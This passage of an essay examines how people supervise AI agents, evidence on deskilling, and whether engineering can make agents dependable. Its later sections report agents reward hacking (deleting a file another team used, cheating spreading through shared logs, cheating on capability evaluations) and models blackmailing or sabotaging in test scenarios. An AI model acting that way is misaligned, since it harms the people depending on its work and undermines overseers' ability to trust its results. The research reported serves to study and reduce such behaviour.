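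This was partly because they gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were fairly easy to review. Stepping in halfway could also waste effort. One participant found that a redirected agent didn't get back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. This makes a rising interruption rate still harder to interpret, since people may be interrupting agents to abandon the work rather than correct it.

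People reviewed the result more carefully when more was at stake. One programmer read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. But many also took shortcuts. They trusted plans and test results, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in arguing that oversight wears people down. They also skimmed changes for anything odd and trusted the agent more on unfamiliar subjects. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line, but admitted they didn't know the language well enough to judge the code.

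The most worrying of these habits is trusting the agent more on unfamiliar subjects, where people are least able to catch its mistakes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary rather than lazy, because there is more material than anyone could read. That may be right, but people can still miss errors when they take necessary shortcuts. The study also had only 17 participants, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. Passi co-wrote both the study and the later argument about overseers, so the interviews are not a fully independent test of that argument.

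For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 programmers working on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then had each one draw a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The paper distinguishes between monitoring, when participants followed the agent's work, and waiting, when they did something else. Some planned a task for another agent while they waited, and one said they might watch YouTube. Many switched between monitoring and waiting during a single run.

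The diagrams differ from Sheridan's older model of supervisory control, which treated assessing the work as part of monitoring. These programmers reviewed the work in a separate stage after the agent finished, and they checked the result several ways before accepting it. Some flaws in a plan showed up only then, because the agent had guessed where the instructions had gaps.

Park and colleagues also studied 102 Reddit discussions and found that programmers were putting more of their effort into planning. A detailed plan with clear limits let them stop watching, and some reported leaving agents to run for days. Others had one agent criticise another's plan, or wrote the corrections they kept making into files for agents to read before future tasks. The discussions probably overrepresent enthusiasts, and people who write at length about supervising agents may supervise them more carefully than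 most.

In these studies, experienced programmers still supervise their agents, but they do much of it before and after the work and pay little attention during it. These findings don't fully fit either reading. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, warn that if people review only the finished result, a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone checks it.

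### Newer figures and a new default

Anthropic's later figures also suggest that people save their attention for plans, which they find more worth judging than a long series of commands. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests for individual actions, up from the 93% it reported in March. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless.

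Many users had also stopped seeing the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed them or chosen not to be asked again about commands. These habits now affect a lot of working time. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, although users were presumably doing something else for some of that time while the agent worked.

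The February study could not count missed errors, but Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands did. That experiment tested people approving individual actions, so it doesn't settle how well experienced users catch errors when they let an agent run and step in later. Researchers could test that by planting errors in long unattended runs of real work and counting how many the users stopped, how many they found in review and how many they missed.

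According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions with auto mode's automated check switched on. The February study treated automatic approval as a choice that users made as they gained experience. Beginners now get something similar by default, so a rise in unattended work would no longer show that people trust agents more.

Paying closer attention may not give people more say in the result. In a trial with 50 professional analysts, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) found that 86% of the time, the analysts chose the option the agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

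## Do people lose skill and judgement when agents do the work?

The analysts who usually chose the option their agent favoured may have been capable of reaching their own view. People often call any such effect "deskilling", but the word properly means losing an ability by leaving the work to a machine. For example, a bookkeeper who has closed the books for twenty years may get worse at it once an agent takes over. The term doesn't cover a new colleague who starts work alongside the agent and never learns the job, or a manager who knows what a suspicious invoice looks like but has stopped checking for them.

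Researchers need a different test for each case. To show that the bookkeeper has lost a skill, they have to measure how well the bookkeeper works without AI, both before and after the agent arrived. To show that AI keeps people from learning, they have to compare beginners who had it with beginners who did not. The manager might pass any test taken alone, so researchers can detect deferred judgement only by testing the manager with an AI present. The remedies also differ, since the bookkeeper needs practice, the new colleague needs teaching, and the manager mainly needs time and a reason to check the agent's work.

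Most studies of these effects have looked at chatbots or medical software, not agents.

### Experienced doctors without their AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software marks anything in the video that looks like a growth. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The centres then used it on some dates and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

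The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 examinations after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The result barely changed when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

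However, AI was not the only change. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could have happened by chance if those rates came from an unusually good few months.

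Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they started using it. Either the software did not make up for the lost skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues have since described their study as hypothesis-generating, not definitive.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of detection software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations at the start and 27.2% at the end. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% after they stopped using it. Once the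 researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations, the less experienced group showed no real improvement from start to end.

The trial can't rule out a loss of skill either. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a final rate as low as roughly 23%, which would be a fall almost as large as the Polish one. Less experienced doctors also tend to improve with practice, which could hide some damage from the software.

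Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may be temporary. Budzyń and colleagues suspect doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. If so, the Polish doctors still knew what an adenoma looked like but searched for it less carefully, which makes them more like the manager than the bookkeeper. An earlier experiment that both teams cite found that doctors moved their eyes less while the software was on.

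There is therefore little evidence that AI destroys established skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues also cite research showing that heavy use of automation worsened pilots' manual flying, but an autopilot resembles an invoice agent even less than detection software does.

### Programmers learning something new

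The evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the full answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

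The AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen was a research fellow. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which is too small a gap to rule out chance. Scores differed most on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is probably how they learned.

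Results also varied with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who let it write the code and then questioned it about the result scored 86%. These groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have asked better questions.

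The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged copying. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years of coding experience, so the problem is not limited to people new to a profession. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people who use an agent spend less time working out what to ask, but they did not test this.

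Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested a coding agent with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so its users had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code.

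All the students then had 20 minutes to extend their pages without the agent. The agent users did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. That comparison is less reliable than the others, because a student who did well with only the chatbot was probably a stronger programmer. The researchers could adjust for this only with a 12-question test.

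Students who pasted in prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code least. With the agent, novices produced first versions as accurate as the experts' but understood them less well, so an employer who saw only the finished page could not have told who would be able to repair it. The students preferred the agent even though they reported understanding less.

This is direct evidence about an agent, but it comes from a single session and measures only whether people understood one piece of work. A programmer who can't explain the agent's code may still write good code alone. The experiment shows how using an agent could hinder learning, because students who skip the work miss what it would have taught them, but it was too short to show whether their skills suffered.

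### Judgement that people keep but stop using

The largest study of people deferring to a chatbot's judgement is *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic. They looked for conversations in which a chatbot could give a user a false picture of reality, make a moral judgement for them, or take over a decision that depended on their values. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot.

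Even the most common kind of severe case, in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made something up, occurred in only about one conversation in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Some users asked what to say to a partner, apparently sent the answer word for word and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

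These users had not necessarily lost any ability. Under the study's definition, a person can be capable of writing an honest message and still send one that doesn't express what they value. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, and it can't show that the users would have judged better alone. The classification is also fairly rough. Claude's ratings came within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four steps, so a mild case could easily be rated as moderate.

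Users gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on customer satisfaction would miss the problem. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of users sending ratings may have changed.

All of this concerns chat, where the user still has to send the message or make the decision. Deference was much more common in the trial with the 50 analysts, which is closer to office work with agents.

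Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also cite a 2025 study in which Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. The study deserves more caution than it usually gets. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a self-reflection tool for AI users, people who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity across brain networks for memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling them, and some effects lingered when they later wrote without AI.

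Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise the original study's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in its results. They also question whether others could reproduce the analysis, and say the study omits important details of its procedures. Even if the recordings are sound, people who do less of the writing should show less of the brain activity that goes with it, which does not mean they can no longer write. The reported lingering effects would be more serious, but a larger study would have to confirm them.

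### When AI helps people learn

AI tools made for teaching give some reason for optimism. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59. A gain of 0.32 would move a median student to about the 63rd percentile. Most of the exams were supervised and on paper, so students couldn't use AI on them. By contrast, Shen and Tamkin's AI group scored about 0.74 standard deviations lower than the other group, enough to move a median programmer to about the 23rd percentile.

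*StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors were equally good at preparing students for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. But it counted any difference under a quarter of a standard deviation as equal, a margin more than three-quarters the size of the gain in the university trial.

Ordinary chatbots may sometimes help people learn too, not just purpose-built tutors. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave undergraduates off-the-shelf AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it. On later tests without AI, these students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than students who had studied without it, and the gain was still there a week later. The quality of their essays hardly changed.

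The difference may come partly from people's goals. Contractor and Reyes's students were there to learn about a topic, while Shen and Tamkin's programmers were told to finish quickly. This is only a guess, because no trial has varied the goal and the tool separately. But it matters for agents because people usually use them to get work done.

Working with AI can teach people even when the AI isn't designed as a tutor. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with detection software did better later. Six people are too few to draw a firm conclusion from, and the larger Norwegian trial found no lasting improvement. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes that coding agents should help developers keep learning as they work. An invoice agent could also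 explain why it held a payment, although a busy manager might not read the explanation.

### Following people over time

Most of the experiments on learning lasted a few hours or weeks, but professional skills can take years to build and perhaps years to lose. Few studies follow the same people for longer. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 professional software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. Of the engineers, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used AI. The engineers shifted their attention from creating code towards checking it, and took on "supervisory engineering work", Vella and Blincoe's term for directing, evaluating and correcting an AI. They felt more productive, but found it harder to stay absorbed in their work.

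The study relies on engineers' self-reports and covers coding assistants in general, at a time when fewer of them were agents. Vella and Blincoe also asked about skills but left the answers out of this paper. Their results show that engineers were practising some skills less and others more, but they don't show whether engineers had become worse at anything.

*PAUSE* describes a longer study of 3.2 million student interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve for them. They also remembered less of that material in later supervised tests. This is the best sign so far that the failure to learn can last, but it concerns students who had access to a chatbot, not workers who delegate to agents.

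*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such evidence is hard to get. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. AI companies have records of millions of people at work, but these show only what people did with AI, not what they could do without it. A company could check for skill loss by giving its staff a short test without AI every few months and comparing the results with how much they delegate.

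### What carries over to agents

The tools in these studies differ from an office agent in ways that affect how far the results apply.

| Study | Tool | Main difference from an office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues; Pedersen and colleagues | Detection software | The doctor still does the whole examination |
| Shen and Tamkin | Chat assistant | The programmer decides what to ask and how to use the answer |
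| Balepur and colleagues | Coding agent | The task is short, and the student can review each edit |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Chatbot | The user carries out the decision |
| Contractor and Reyes | General AI tools | The student's aim is to learn |

The sizes of the effects don't carry over to agents, but some of the likely causes probably do. People learn partly by making mistakes and fixing them, and an agent that handles a whole job leaves fewer chances for this than a chat assistant does. New staff who use agents therefore risk missing more learning than Shen and Tamkin's programmers did. The Polish and Norwegian results are a poorer guide because those doctors kept practising while the software ran, whereas a bookkeeper may leave closing the books entirely to an agent. The gains from tutoring are the least likely to carry over, unless employers set aside time for learning.

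### Whether the lost skills still matter

Losing a skill that nobody needs does no harm. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of navigating by the stars, which people with satellite navigation can forget without becoming less able to run their own lives. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less effort scanning each frame of video might spend more on reaching hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about a growth.

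Even losing a useful skill can be a good trade. Suppose a bookkeeper working alone used to catch 80% of bad invoices. With an agent, the two of them catch 90%, but after a year the bookkeeper alone would catch only 60%. The office still catches more bad invoices than before as long as the agent is available for more than two-thirds of the invoices.

But this calculation assumes the agent is either working properly or switched off. An agent that is running but making unusual mistakes is more dangerous, because somebody has to notice them, and that may take the skill that has faded. Bainbridge made this point about plant operators. Shen and Tamkin accept that programmers will have less need to remember the exact wording of commands. Their quiz tested the skills needed to check an AI's work, and the group that used AI fell furthest behind in finding errors.

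The reply is weaker where something else can catch the mistake. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, and anyone can call a supplier to confirm a bank account number without knowing how to close the books. An office therefore needs to preserve only the skills that would catch or repair errors its other safeguards miss. The US Naval Academy restored one such skill in 2015, when it resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly because an enemy could interfere with satellite signals.

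Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular periods without AI and separately track doctors' performance with and without it. If a Polish centre had recorded only its results with the software on, it would have seen a detection rate of about 25% and not known that its doctors were finding less on days without it.

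## Can better engineering make agents dependable, and would that settle the matter?

Many of the worries about agents would shrink if engineers could make agents dependable. When an agent hardly ever makes mistakes, an office can safely let its bookkeeper's skills fade, and tired reviewers do little harm because there are few errors for them to miss. There is good evidence that engineers can reduce some kinds of failure, but other kinds have barely changed, and dependable agents would create problems of their own.

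### Average success and reliability

Most tests of agents report only the share of tasks the agent completed. This figure doesn't measure reliability, which is how consistently an agent does a task correctly across repeated runs and changed conditions. Two agents might each process 100 kinds of invoice repeatedly and get 80% of payments right. The first always gets the same 80 kinds right and the other 20 wrong, so the manager can learn which ones to do by hand. The second gets each kind right four times out of five, so the manager can't predict which payments will go wrong.

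In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this difference. The Princeton University team includes both Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue for treating AI as normal technology. The team took four components of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where an average success rate has never been enough.

| Component | What it covers | Example in the office |
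|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost | The agent treats the same invoice the same way on Monday and Tuesday |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still works when a tool fails, data changes format or someone rewords the instruction | "Settle this month's bills" works as well as "pay this month's invoices" |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong | The agent is less sure about the payments it gets wrong |
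| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does | An error delays a payment instead of sending money to a stranger |

They split these components into twelve measures. The one for consistent results is

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completes task t. A task that the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, and a task it completes half the time scores 0. The first invoice agent therefore scores 1 and the second scores 0.36, despite their identical averages. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

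Rabanser and colleagues average the first three components into an overall score but report safety separately, because an agent that behaved well 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1% would still get an excellent average.

### What two years of new models changed

The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and changed bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier team had found mistakes in the rest. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

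Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways of doing the same task.

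Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their real success rate. But to help a manager choose which payments to check, an agent also has to be less confident about the payments it gets wrong than the ones it gets right. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every payment, and gets 80% of them right, doesn't help the manager choose. Recent models generally got better at separating their correct answers from their mistakes on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest got worse. The most common rule violation on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund, which is discouraging for anyone who wants an agent to pay suppliers.

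Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks, one scaffold for each, and a language model to judge violations. They ran their tests before the strongest models of late 2026 came out. Their results show that reliability did not automatically improve with accuracy, but they don't rule out that it can improve. They suspect that developers deliberately worked on confidence and safety, the areas with the clearest gains. If so, progress on consistency may have been slow mainly because developers were not aiming for it.

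### A hundred steps in a row

An agent that rarely makes an error on any one step can still fail often on long jobs. If it gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. At 99% per step, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 37%. At 99.9%, it is about 90%. To have a 99% chance over all 100 steps, the agent could make only about one error in every 10,000 steps.

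However, an agent's errors are often not independent. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs of 100 steps each and makes 100 errors, an error rate of 1% per step. If all the errors fall in ten jobs, the other 90 are flawless. Such bunching is plausible because one error can lead to others.

The formula also assumes that every error is final, while agents can often notice a mistake and fix it. If a check catches and repairs a share c of the errors before they do any harm, the chance of a good result becomes

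(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

If an agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time, adding a check that catches 90% of its errors raises its chance of completing 100 steps successfully from 37% to 90%. Cutting the agent's own error rate tenfold would have the same effect. Engineers have long used such checks to build dependable systems from less dependable parts. Some computer memory, for example, stores extra bits for detecting and repairing bits that flip by accident.

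Repeating a decision is another way to correct errors. An office could have its agent decide three times whether to pay an invoice and go with the majority. The erratic agent, which gets every kind of invoice right 80% of the time, would then be right about 90% of the time, or 98% with nine votes, as long as the errors were independent. The agent that always gets the same 20 kinds wrong would not improve. The erratic agent may therefore be easier for engineers to fix, even if the manager finds it harder to work with.

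Checking an agent's work does not help if the check makes the same mistake as the agent. If the agent accepts a forged email as proof that a new bank account is genuine, a second copy of the same model may well accept it too. Phoning the supplier is a better check because it relies on different information.

### How often agents cheat

Some agent failures are shortcuts rather than mistakes. Researchers call this kind of cheating "reward hacking", which is much the same as specification gaming. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

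Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences mean little, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is clear.

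This is good evidence for the engineering view. All the agents faced the same scenarios, so frequent cheating can't be an unavoidable result of building agents on language models. Some developers have found ways to reduce it. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. It pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

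A model that rarely cheats in these scenarios may still behave badly elsewhere. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the model with the lowest cheating rate tends to pursue whatever an AI grader would reward and is poor at working out what users want. This is one commentator's judgement rather than a measurement, but an agent could pass tests for blatant cheating while often doing something slightly different from what its user asked.

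Agents may also behave worse in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which shared a record of their team's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

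The habit also carried over to new work. The agents were given a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. The same thing could happen in an office where all the agents read the same log, if one discovered that marking a disputed invoice as "resolved" removes it from the list. The manager would have to correct the invoice and also delete the example from the log.

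Cheating also makes progress harder to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that cheats may appear to have an ability it lacks. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that the problem could grow if more capable models get better at finding new ways to cheat. Agents could then appear more dependable partly because they had become better at cheating on the tests.

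### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers can't train an agent on every situation it will meet, so they need training that carries over to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using the kind of test in which models had resorted to blackmail. Each test puts a model in a fictional scenario with a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

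The researchers concluded that the misbehaviour came mainly from a gap in training. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough for chatbots but not for agents.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in scenarios very similar to the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI refused, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The researchers consider this kind of training risky because it removes the visible misbehaviour and leaves most of the underlying problem.

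A very different set of examples worked better. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked the AI for advice and got a careful answer. The AI had no tools and faced no dilemma itself. This training cut misbehaviour to 1% or less with a small fraction of the data that near-copies needed for a similar result, and the model also did better in a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, as the rate was 19% without a step in which Claude rewrote its first answers to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

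These results are good evidence for the engineers' view, because the researchers found a cause, tested several remedies and learned which ones also worked in new situations. But they worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and Anthropic was assessing its own products. Kutasov and colleagues do not think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also say their audits can't rule out a situation in which Claude would take a harmful action on its own.

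Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His account is compatible with the earlier one, because he was describing what usually happens rather than how one method carried over in particular experiments. Together they suggest that developers can sometimes produce lasting good behaviour but can't yet count on it.

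Developers also can't always explain a failure. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for two recent cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to ABC News. Engineers can still limit the damage from a fault they can't explain, but they have less reason to believe that a repair has removed the fault.

### How well agents do real work

An agent can follow every rule and still hand in poor work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

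The share of satisfactory projects rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, from 2.5% to 41.3%. A customer who has to deal with the failures would notice a smaller change, because the share of unsatisfactory projects fell from 97.5% to 58.7%. Agents are improving quickly, but they still fail so often that few customers would yet accept their work without checking it.

Epoch AI got similar results when it tested models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe giving models regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and grading the results by the standards they apply to people. They give several reasons why ordinary benchmarks can mislead, including that many cover only work that is easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

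Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that October round, averaging 65% each. In the next round, published in November, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. If the rounds are comparable, Anthropic's leading model improved a lot within weeks and OpenAI's didn't improve. But GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, so an agent can be among the best on one kind of dependability and fall behind on another.

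Even Fable 5.2 did not meet Epoch's standard for employees on any task. A research plan that satisfies four-fifths of the requirements may save a researcher a day, but someone still has to find and supply the rest. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for having agents check their own work.

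The remaining faults may be harder to spot. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. A manager can catch an invented supplier by checking a list, but only someone who knows the business would notice that an agent had negotiated a slightly worse contract than it should have.

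### More dependable agents get more to do

Suppose engineers cut an agent's error rate to a tenth of what it was. An office using the agent will see fewer total errors only if it gives the agent less than ten times as many tasks as before. If it gives the agent twenty times as many, total errors double.

In the table, an office starts with an agent that handles 300 payments a month. The office then switches to a better agent, which handles expense claims, refunds and customer credits as well as payments. Each error costs $100. Checking a task takes 20 seconds of a manager's time at $30 an hour and, for simplicity, catches every error.

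| Each month | First agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 6,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Errors | 3 | 6 |
| Cost of checking every task | $50 | $1,000 |
| Losses if nobody checks | $300 | $600 |

The manager should check everything the first agent does, because $50 of checking prevents $300 of losses. Checking the better agent's work costs more than it saves, so a sensible manager stops. Errors and checking together then cost 10 cents per task instead of about 17, and the office gets far more done. It is better off overall, but nobody looks at individual payments any more, and six errors a month go through where none did before.

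The manager in this example stops checking for a sound reason, not out of fatigue or carelessness. But if each error cost more than about $167, checking the better agent would still save money, so an office might keep a person checking large transfers long after it had stopped reviewing expense claims.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers could review the output before using it. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if nobody checks its work. Each gain in reliability therefore makes it reasonable to leave agents unattended on more tasks. They also warn that people could use good reliability scores to justify deploying an agent too soon.

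Some evidence suggests that people already respond this way. Experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, and Anthropic now routinely gives its models access that it would have refused a year earlier. Neither fact proves that reliability caused the change, since convenience and competition also encourage delegation. As the time horizons METR measures lengthen, offices could consider handing over more jobs, which adds to the pressure to delegate.

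The assumed twentyfold increase in work may be too high, though. Economists have studied a similar question since 1865, when William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal, because steam power would become worth using for more purposes. In many modern cases the effect is only partial. People with more efficient cars drive somewhat more but still save fuel. An office has only so many invoices, so total errors in paying them would almost certainly fall. The extra work would have to come from tasks nobody had thought worth automating before, which are the hardest to predict.

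### The engineers' best answer

Engineers can reply that error rates sometimes fall faster than use grows. Airlines carried more than ten times as many passengers in 2019 as in 1970, yet fewer people died in crashes. More flying gave the industry more incidents to learn from and more reason to invest in safety. Agents produce detailed logs and can repeat a test task thousands of times, so developers could in principle learn even faster.

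They can aim to reduce the size of errors as well as their number. In the example above, a daily limit on payments and a delay before money leaves the account would make six errors less costly than three were before. Rabanser and colleagues recommend a form of earned autonomy, in which companies would require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a supervised trial to unattended work, and the requirements would rise with its autonomy.

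Better still, engineers could make agents that refer doubtful tasks to a person. If the better agent flagged the 120 tasks it was least confident about each month, and five of the six errors were among them, the manager could check those tasks in 40 minutes, at a cost of $20, and prevent $500 of losses. People would then review the cases where their judgement is most useful and keep some practice at deciding them. This would answer much of the argument that autonomy makes people worse at overseeing agents. But it depends on agents being less confident when they are wrong, and that is one of the abilities that have improved least consistently.

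Engineers can say that a changed relationship is not necessarily a worse one. Lifts used to have human operators. Passengers now ride alone and rarely think about the machinery, and few feel that they have lost control of their lives as a result. People tolerate depending on many things they can't check or repair because those things work and somebody inspects them.

I think this is the right standard for many office tasks, and it would be unreasonable to keep a person approving routine payments just to preserve the old arrangement.

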